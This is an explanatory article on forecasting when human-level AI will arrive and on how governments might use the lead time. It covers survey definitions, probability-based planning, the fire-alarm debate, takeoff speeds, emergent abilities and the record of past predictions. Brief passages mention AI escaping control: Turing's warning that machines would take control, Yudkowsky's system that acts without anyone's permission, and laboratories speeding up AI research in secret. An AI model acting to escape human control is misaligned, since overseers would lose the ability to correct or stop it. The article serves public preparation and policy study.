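# Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI and using the lead time for public preparation

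## What is being forecast, and what counts as lead time

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most or all of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the mid-20th century. The practical questions are whether governments and other institutions can foresee its arrival early enough to prepare, and what they can do with that time.

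In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines could think and remarked that "we can only see a short distance ahead". That line now opens *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues on what might follow human-level AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

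Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared advance notice of AI's arrival to a message from aliens. In a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity telling it to call when it landed. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), according to a TIME profile of him, the aliens email thirty to fifty years ahead and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. In July 2023 Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that humanity had come back and read the message, according to the transcript in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023). In that version, the ignored message was Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect the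 machines to take control.

The story is about a failure to answer, but it makes the date too easy to predict, because the aliens know when they set out. The date of human-level AI depends on research nobody has done yet and on money that the forecasts themselves help to attract, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND. Russell recognised the difficulty, and Robin Hanson's review of the book, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, quotes him calling the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable. Russell estimated that it would take around eighty years, but added that it could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing.

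By late 2026, people who draft budgets and laws are considering when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts have moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term, and that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect arrival within one to four years. Genewein and colleagues call human-level AI a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations. They list work that AI runs have already done, including a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Setting up extra unemployment insurance or a retraining programme takes years of legislative and administrative work, so policymakers now need to compare the time required to prepare with the time available, which was hardly necessary when forecasts pointed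 to 2050.

### The versions of human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. They also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

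A median forecast is either the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely or the middle answer from a group of forecasters. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suspect the way they asked the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) would be automated and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have considered physical work or actual adoption, despite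 the instructions. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found the same gap. Changing the definition can therefore move the forecast by decades, even when it should make little difference.

Surveys also use the same term for different thresholds. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2023 survey's definition is stricter because it covers every task and requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of reaching their threshold by around 2040–2050, which is close to the 2023 survey's 2047 but refers to an easier milestone. Even specialists can confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues, whose text came mainly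 from language models with human checking, at one point attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to the 2023 survey. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told to disregard.

Laboratories and forecasting platforms prefer the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and define it in several ways. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it makes "most", and it includes autonomy, which the survey definitions do not mention. Judging by heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company has since given the term less prominence. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.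 A system could meet that standard and fail OpenAI's, since matching the median person is less demanding than outperforming people at their jobs.

Even a precise definition of human-level AI depends on thresholds that could be set differently. In a 2016 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone worried about jobs, he suggested, might instead choose 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and no more than a human worker's cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might look only at a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will reach the 90th percentile of skill at any price. Forecasts based on these definitions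 predict different events, and forecasters rarely publish the thresholds they use.

Some researchers go further and deny that there is a threshold to forecast, because AI far exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others. Sarma and colleagues observe that a definition requiring human-level performance on every task survives this objection, since AI meets it only when its weakest skill passes the human level. But progress toward that point is hard to measure. A system ahead of people in 80% of fields may be close to it or far away, depending on what the other 20% contains. The definition also sets a late arrival date. Muehlhauser expected that by the time a machine reached human level in the last occupation on any list, it would be vastly better than people at many of the others. A government that waited for full automation of labour before declaring that human-level AI had arrived would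 already have faced most of the consequences.

### Three dates of arrival

People who agree on a definition of human-level AI can still mean different events by "arrival". Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates. The capability date is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The deployment date is when it is part of widely used products and workflows. The date of social change is when it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

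The intervals can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That delay is a weak guide to how long AI's effects will take, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. But it shows how a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

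Survey dates come first in this sequence because Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility. They counted an individual task on their list as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, get a machine to do it if the laboratory chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before any machine that does it exists.

Protections against dangerous uses need to be in place by the capability date. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so ways to test it and government access to unreleased systems must be ready by then. The degree of danger also depends on obstacles outside the laboratory, and this ability may well appear before human-level AI, however that is defined. Rules about use, such as who is liable for an AI system's mistakes or what a hospital may delegate to it, start to matter at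 the deployment date, which legal or commercial constraints can delay.

For displaced workers, the date of social change matters most, and officials can watch wages and layoffs and respond as they change. But Sarma and colleagues say the insurance and retraining schemes have to exist before the layoffs begin. They add that the usual adjustments might not be enough if AI automated a broad range of cognitive work at once. In their view, support for research and for training specialists should not depend on any of the three dates, since starting and stopping it with each new estimate is costly.

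### Lead time and preparation time

Lead time is the time between a warning good enough to act on and the arrival it warns of. Preparation time is the time from the decision to take a measure until the measure works. If the lead time is *L* years, the preparation time is *P* and the delay between the warning and the decision is *D*, the measure is ready at arrival only if *L* ≥ *D* + *P*. In Russell's story, the delay takes up all of the lead time. "Arrival" here means whichever of the three dates the measure is meant to prepare for, so the same forecast can leave ample time for a retraining scheme and none for a rule on laboratory security.

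Nobody knows *L* in advance, but a forecaster can estimate *F*(*t*), the probability that human-level AI arrives within *t* years from now. If work starts today, a measure with preparation time *P* is finished in time with probability 1 − *F*(*P*).

A hypothetical forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 25% within four and 50% within ten, so the median forecast is ten years. In this example, three measures start today.

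| Preparation time | Chance that arrival comes first | Chance that the measure is finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 90% |
| 4 years | 25% | 75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |

If a forecaster's median date for human-level AI is ten years away, a ten-year programme started now has about a 50% chance of finishing in time. If the same forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival within two years, a government that wants to be 90% sure of finishing can count on only two years of lead time.

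A second hypothetical forecaster also has a median of ten years, but gives a 1% chance of arrival within two years and 5% within four. On this forecast, the four-year measure has a 95% chance of being finished in time, instead of 75%. The medians alone would not show this difference, which lies in the early part of the distribution. How small a risk to insist on there depends on the consequences of acting too early or too late.

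Waiting also raises the risk that a measure comes too late. Suppose the government waits two years, during which human-level AI doesn't arrive and the government learns nothing else that would change the original forecast. Under that forecast, there was a 90% chance of no arrival in the first two years and a 15% chance of arrival in the next two. A two-year measure begun after the wait therefore has a 15/90, or about 17%, chance of coming too late, compared with 10% if it had begun at once. Seen from today, deciding to wait cuts the chance of finishing the measure in time from 90% to 75%.

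Real forecasts have the same shape. The 2023 survey put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027, four years ahead, and a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years ahead. For full automation of labour, the 10% date was 2037. The dates for the two definitions are 69 years apart at the median but only ten years apart at the 10% level, so a cautious planner has less reason to care which definition is right. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that the median is useful for decisions, arguing that uncertainty widens very quickly when the quantity being forecast may be growing exponentially or faster.

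Even so, people use even odds for planning. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That trigger may suit a promise that a company can keep within weeks, but a public authority that used it for a measure needing two years would have less than an even chance of finishing before AGI arrived.

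### How far to trust the early percentages

All of this assumes that the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occur. If one in five of those events occur, the two-year measure above has an 80% chance of being finished in time instead of 90%.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Weather forecasters get new ones every day, but forecasters of human-level AI have none, because its arrival is a single event that has not happened. Even if it arrived next year, that would not prove wrong a forecast that gave it a 10% chance of arriving then.

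The alternative is to judge forecasters by their record on other questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Their skill at questions that close within a year or so, such as whether a system will reach a given score on a test, may not carry over to a vaguely defined event many years off. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues concede about their own respondents. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured argument with each other.

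A planner can make some progress without choosing between forecasts by testing the same measure against several of them. The two invented forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the next two years, but both give the ten-year programme an even chance of finishing in time. If that is not good enough, the programme needs a faster version, whichever forecaster is better calibrated.

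## Arguments over whether the arrival would be noticed in advance

If a government could count on a clear sign that human-level AI was a few years away, it could wait for that sign to start preparing and would depend much less on forecasts. Researchers disagree about whether such a sign will come, and some doubt that human-level AI will arrive at a single moment.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known case against expecting a warning sign is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. It starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They piped smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to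 care. In five of the eight groups made up of three genuine participants, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

If three people each have a 75% chance of reporting smoke and ignore one another, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. In the actual experiment, someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups, according to a passage from the original paper that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Beyond fire alarms*. Only three of the 24 people reported the smoke, and only one did so in the first four minutes.

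Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person stays calm while checking how the others react, sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is ringing and knows that everyone else knows, so people can leave without embarrassment.

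Eight groups is a small sample, but the general effect is well supported. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. In one of Fischer's experiments, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

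The presence of other people influences a person's reaction least when the danger is obvious to everyone. This supports Yudkowsky's argument more than it weakens it, because he claims that the signs of human-level AI will never be obvious.

### Why the signs might stay arguable

In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that a problem nobody knows how to solve feels about equally far off whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, so everyone else, who knows less, will be more surprised than Wright and Fermi were.

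Two hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. Fermi's estimate was also a reasonable warning, because 90% confidence that something is impossible leaves a 10% chance that it isn't, and a cautious government would prepare for a 10% chance of atomic weapons.

Even a perfect forecaster might give little warning of human-level AI. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and human-level AI arrives the first time it lands on 1. The expected wait is always twenty years, even just before the final roll. The chance of arrival within two years is always 1 − 0.95², just under 10%, so a government that waits for a more alarming forecast will still be waiting when the AI arrives. Yudkowsky describes AI progress in a similar way, with each breakthrough leaving people as unsure as before about how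 many more they need. This model is wrong if progress comes in visible stages.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the reason researchers give for long forecasts, which is that their work is painfully hard. He reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. At a conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage in two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a new method raised the Winograd score from 50–60% to perhaps 70%. The Winograd forecast had not been proved wrong when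 Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought that people who couldn't say much about the next two years should not be sure about the next ten.

His last reason is that there will never be a sign before AGI itself that everyone accepts. When a machine does something impressive, people learn something about the machine, but they also learn that the task was easier than they had thought. Deep Blue's 1997 win at chess mostly taught them about chess, and any later achievement can be read the same way.

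The record since 2017 supports Yudkowsky on this point. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that machines have managed chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving, all once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, without most people concluding that it was. ChatGPT came closer to serving as an alarm, since attention to AI safety increased markedly after its release. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the final years before AGI objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does a good deal of both, and people still disagree about AGI.

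He was less clearly right about what people would be willing to say. He expected that talk of AGI within ten years might become respectable only very shortly before it arrived. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, leaders of AI laboratories were talking about one to four years. It is too early to tell whether such talk became respectable well before AGI's arrival, which would count against him, or whether arrival is close and his timing was good.

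### What survives Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay but disputes its account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* supports her, describing occupants who ignore alarms because they don't recognise the sound or because drills and false alarms have worn them out.

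Grace thinks effective alarms work in several ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They give nervous people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on anyone's own judgement. In schools and dormitories, they signal that someone in authority wants everyone out. Most of these effects come in degrees, and none requires a single moment when the danger becomes common knowledge. She expects concern about AI to grow as it does over a strange smell in an office, where one person mentions it, another agrees, and someone gets up to look.

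She cites risks that people took seriously without any alarm. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, and others opposed them up to the Asilomar conference, which addressed the risk. A relatively small group had already been investigating the hypothesis that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer when a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for it. Several countries then banned the chemicals.

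One reader commented on *Beyond fire alarms* that its examples show only that alarms are rare, which Yudkowsky would accept. The reader worried that people coordinate badly without an alarm, and cited COVID-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Neither set of examples settles much, because each side chose its own.

Grace's reply seriously weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the choice is between acting now and doing nothing until the end, because people can respond by degrees and the evidence they respond to can improve. She does not refute his claim that no natural event will convince everybody, and she tentatively accepts that fear of looking foolish makes groups act too slowly. Her reply also does not refute Yudkowsky's test for that fear. In the test, someone who feels too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of human-level AI within some number of years imagines that everybody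 else accepts the same figure and thinks action is proper. If the reluctance disappears, it was not caused by a lack of evidence.

Grace also points out that somebody has to build a fire alarm. People decide in advance how much smoke should set it off and what everyone should do when it rings. Because the rule is written long before any emergency, people can write it or later follow it without seeming afraid. A government could do the same for AI by choosing a trigger, an observable event that it agrees in advance to act on. The trigger has to be clear enough that officials can't argue about whether it has happened, but it doesn't have to prove that AGI is near.

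### Weaker systems first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a reason to expect plenty of signs that a trigger could detect. Working out how to build a slightly worse version of something is easier than working out how to build the thing itself. On this argument, somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better version could. The world would therefore look very strange before extremely capable AI arrived.

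Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the claim precise enough to check. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the recent rate, it takes about 23 years. If Christiano is right, people would see years of unmistakable economic upheaval before the most extreme change. But he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which output doubles within a year without that earlier four-year doubling.

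Yudkowsky answers that some technologies have no weaker version that matters. The atomic bomb, for example, was not preceded by slightly worse bombs that destroyed slightly smaller cities. He adds that regulation could keep moderately powerful AI out of most of the economy, so that output figures remain unremarkable until a system arrives that can act without anyone's permission.

Even if Christiano is right, his test is limited as a warning of human-level AI because it only compares two speeds of growth. A system that met one of the definitions of AGI could exist in a laboratory while world output was still growing at 3%. The four-year doubling might then be a result of human-level AI, and a warning only of what comes after it. A planner who wants notice of the capability date has to look for weaker systems directly and can't wait for their effects to show up in national accounts.

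### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, tested the idea of gradual progress against the history of other technologies. Its researchers fitted trends to the earlier records of nearly forty measures, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives by weight. They expressed each jump as the number of years of progress it equaled at the earlier rate. In a 2020 summary, they reported ten events that clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend, including the steamship Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. They also found many smaller or less certain jumps.

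Large jumps do happen, but these figures can't be used to estimate how often. The researchers picked many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the list has more jumps than a random sample would. Some jumps are also predictable. Workers spent years building the Great Eastern on the bank of the Thames, and anyone in London could have predicted the new record for size. The bomb surprised the public because its builders kept it secret. For a planner, whether a project is secret may matter more than whether progress jumps.

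Language models also seemed to improve in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply. If dangerous abilities appear like that, testing today's models reveals little about what the next ones will be able to do.

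Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, its expected score is *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
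|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The skill in the left column improves steadily, while the score in the right column stays low and then rises sharply. Someone who measured accuracy digit by digit would have seen the improvement coming. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that most of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under all-or-nothing scoring rules like this one.

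This makes advance warning more likely, but the jumps can still do harm, because a system can become useful suddenly even when its skill grows smoothly. A person who relies on a five-digit sum needs every digit to be right, and an attacker who follows a recipe needs every step to work.

Later work has left the dispute partly open. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which brought the ability out earlier, and used the results to predict when models without that training would acquire it. In their best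 cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That gives some warning, but not much, because the largest training runs have grown several-fold a year. The method also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

### Whether there is a moment to notice

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for a sign that AGI has arrived, because no level of ability brings sudden consequences once a system reaches it. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because anyone could see that it had happened and what it meant. By contrast, when people argued in 2025 over whether OpenAI's model o3 was already AGI, the answer made little practical difference. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if AGI were as momentous as its forecasters believe, its arrival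 should be obvious.

They argue that effects come from use. Companies have to build products around a model, workers have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change, which in their view takes decades. A laboratory's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give a business or a ministry no particular reason to act that day. This fits the long delay between reaching a capability and seeing social change, and it would explain why repeated achievements have not served as an alarm.

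The usual reply is that a definition covering every task still sets a real threshold, even if nothing dramatic happens when AI crosses it. Suppose a system matches experts at 99 of the 100 tasks on a list on Monday and at all 100 on Tuesday. It crosses the threshold on Tuesday, though almost nobody's life changes. The example supports this reply, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about using the threshold as a signal, since only someone testing all 100 tasks would know the date.

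The argument from slow adoption is weaker for dangerous uses, which require only a few users. It is also weaker for AI research, because a company that builds a model can immediately use it to develop the next one without involving customers or regulators.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how AI could speed up AI research. Early systems help a little, later ones help more, and systems close to human level could do most of the work and make research many times faster. The early stages would then take slightly less time than people expect, and the last stages would take much less.

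Outsiders would be late to notice that AI was speeding up AI research. Suppose the public sees a laboratory's models six months after they are built, and the model it sees today was four years of ordinary research short of human level when it was new. If research stays at the ordinary pace, human-level AI is three and a half years away. If AI has made research four times faster since the model was built, the four years of work take one year, half of which has already passed. That leaves six months of warning, too little for a measure that takes two years. More generally, if a new model is *R* years of ordinary research short of human level, AI speeds up research by a factor of *s*, and the public sees the model after *d* years, the lead time is *R*/*s* − *d* years. If this is negative, human-level AI exists before the public sees the model.

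Even if progress is gradual, the public might not notice human-level AI coming. Christiano describes a slow takeoff as an acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm, and a firm can go through every intermediate stage in secret. Yudkowsky gave considerable weight to the possibility that people outside a secret project would see little before the equivalent of Hiroshima. Companies usually want to sell valuable systems, which makes complete secrecy less likely. But a company might keep its best model for its own researchers if it expected the next one to be worth much more.

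The most useful evidence would be how much of AI research AI already does, which laboratories have begun to measure. Sarma and colleagues call this the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They suggest that planners who assume a distant arrival should revise that assumption if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Laboratories are best placed to know when that happens, but each has reasons not to disclose it, including competition and fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore want laboratories to agree now on common measures whose results they could share later, because outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable. A government that uses the 50% figure as its trigger depends on laboratories to report it and needs a way to check their reports.

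## How past predictions about AI turned out

Past forecasts are the best available check on how far to trust new ones. Forecasts of the decade in which human-level AI will arrive are hard to grade because most are vague and many concern dates that have not yet passed. Forecasts of an AI test score a year or two ahead are easier to grade because anyone can soon compare them with the results.

### What the founders expected

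On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. In the speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements".

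Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, as Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) points out. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1967. The other two predictions are hard to prove wrong, because critics disagree about music and many psychological theories are qualitative statements. Simon still stood by his predictions in a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, where he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

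Herbert Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage means people might keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them, so the passage softens only Simon's forecast about employment. His forecast about what machines would be able to do had not come true by 1980.

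I. J. Good revised his predictions several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994 (give or take ten years), sixteen years later than his 1962 date.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine reported that he predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying this. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the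 article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could work on the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

### Whether anyone could have known better

Some people at the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told a 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. The computer experts John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade him to be more optimistic, but he replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser considers the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

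The founders also seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second's in 2022, but the last and largest group has not been wrong so far. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median answer as fifty years, longer than in most later surveys, although respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty.

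Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied AI for less than fifteen hours in the 1950s or 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their dates. If he had spent more than forty hours making a serious estimate for a funder, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. This is impossible to test, and it is easy to believe because he already knew how the predictions had turned out. If he is even roughly right, a government of the time could have had a much better forecast for very little money, since forty hours is one working week, provided that it asked someone other than the most famous people in the field.

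### Dates drawn from computing power

After about 1973, most researchers learned from these failures and stopped naming dates. A later search of the literature found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power to predict when machines would match it.

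One weakness of this method is that estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. Another is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. Muehlhauser cites an estimate, based on Moravec's approach, which implied that anyone could already rent the computing power of a human brain for about $3 an hour in 2015, but nobody had human-level AI to run on it. Moravec estimated in 2009 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power between 2029 and 2039. That forecast is still open, but it could prove correct without showing when human-level AI will arrive.

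Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied on the growth of computing power. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, according to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, he predicted that humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without it, but the second range runs until 2030. Vinge's target was also broader than human-level AI, since it included people whose intelligence had been raised by biology or by close links with computers.

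The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a public bet on it. He expected the singularity, a period of change driven by superhuman AI, around 2045, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*. Neither date has come, so the forecasts based on computing power have lasted better than the founders' forecasts, partly because they were for later dates.

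### The study of ninety-five predictions

A few famous forecasters can't show how forecasters do in general, so *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to find out with a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong turned each of these 95 into a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year given with 50% probability if there was one.

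He and Kaj Sotala used the results to test two common jokes about AI forecasts. The data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only twelve fell within five years of the expected death. They did find a cluster matching the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) falling 16 to 25 years ahead. The usual explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

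Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions in the same 16-to-25-year range. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts were not visibly better at predicting dates.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace explained that the public dataset has no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, and read "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Both researchers agree that the finding was an error.

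Armstrong compared the predictions again, using Grace's rough grouping of the forecasters by occupation. In the table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

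The groups do differ, although the samples are small. AGI researchers may know more than other researchers about how close their goal is. But people who think human-level AI is near are also more likely to choose to work on it, so their early dates may only reflect who enters the field. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* takes this second view and suggests that the bias amounts to decades.

### What is left of the twenty-year rule

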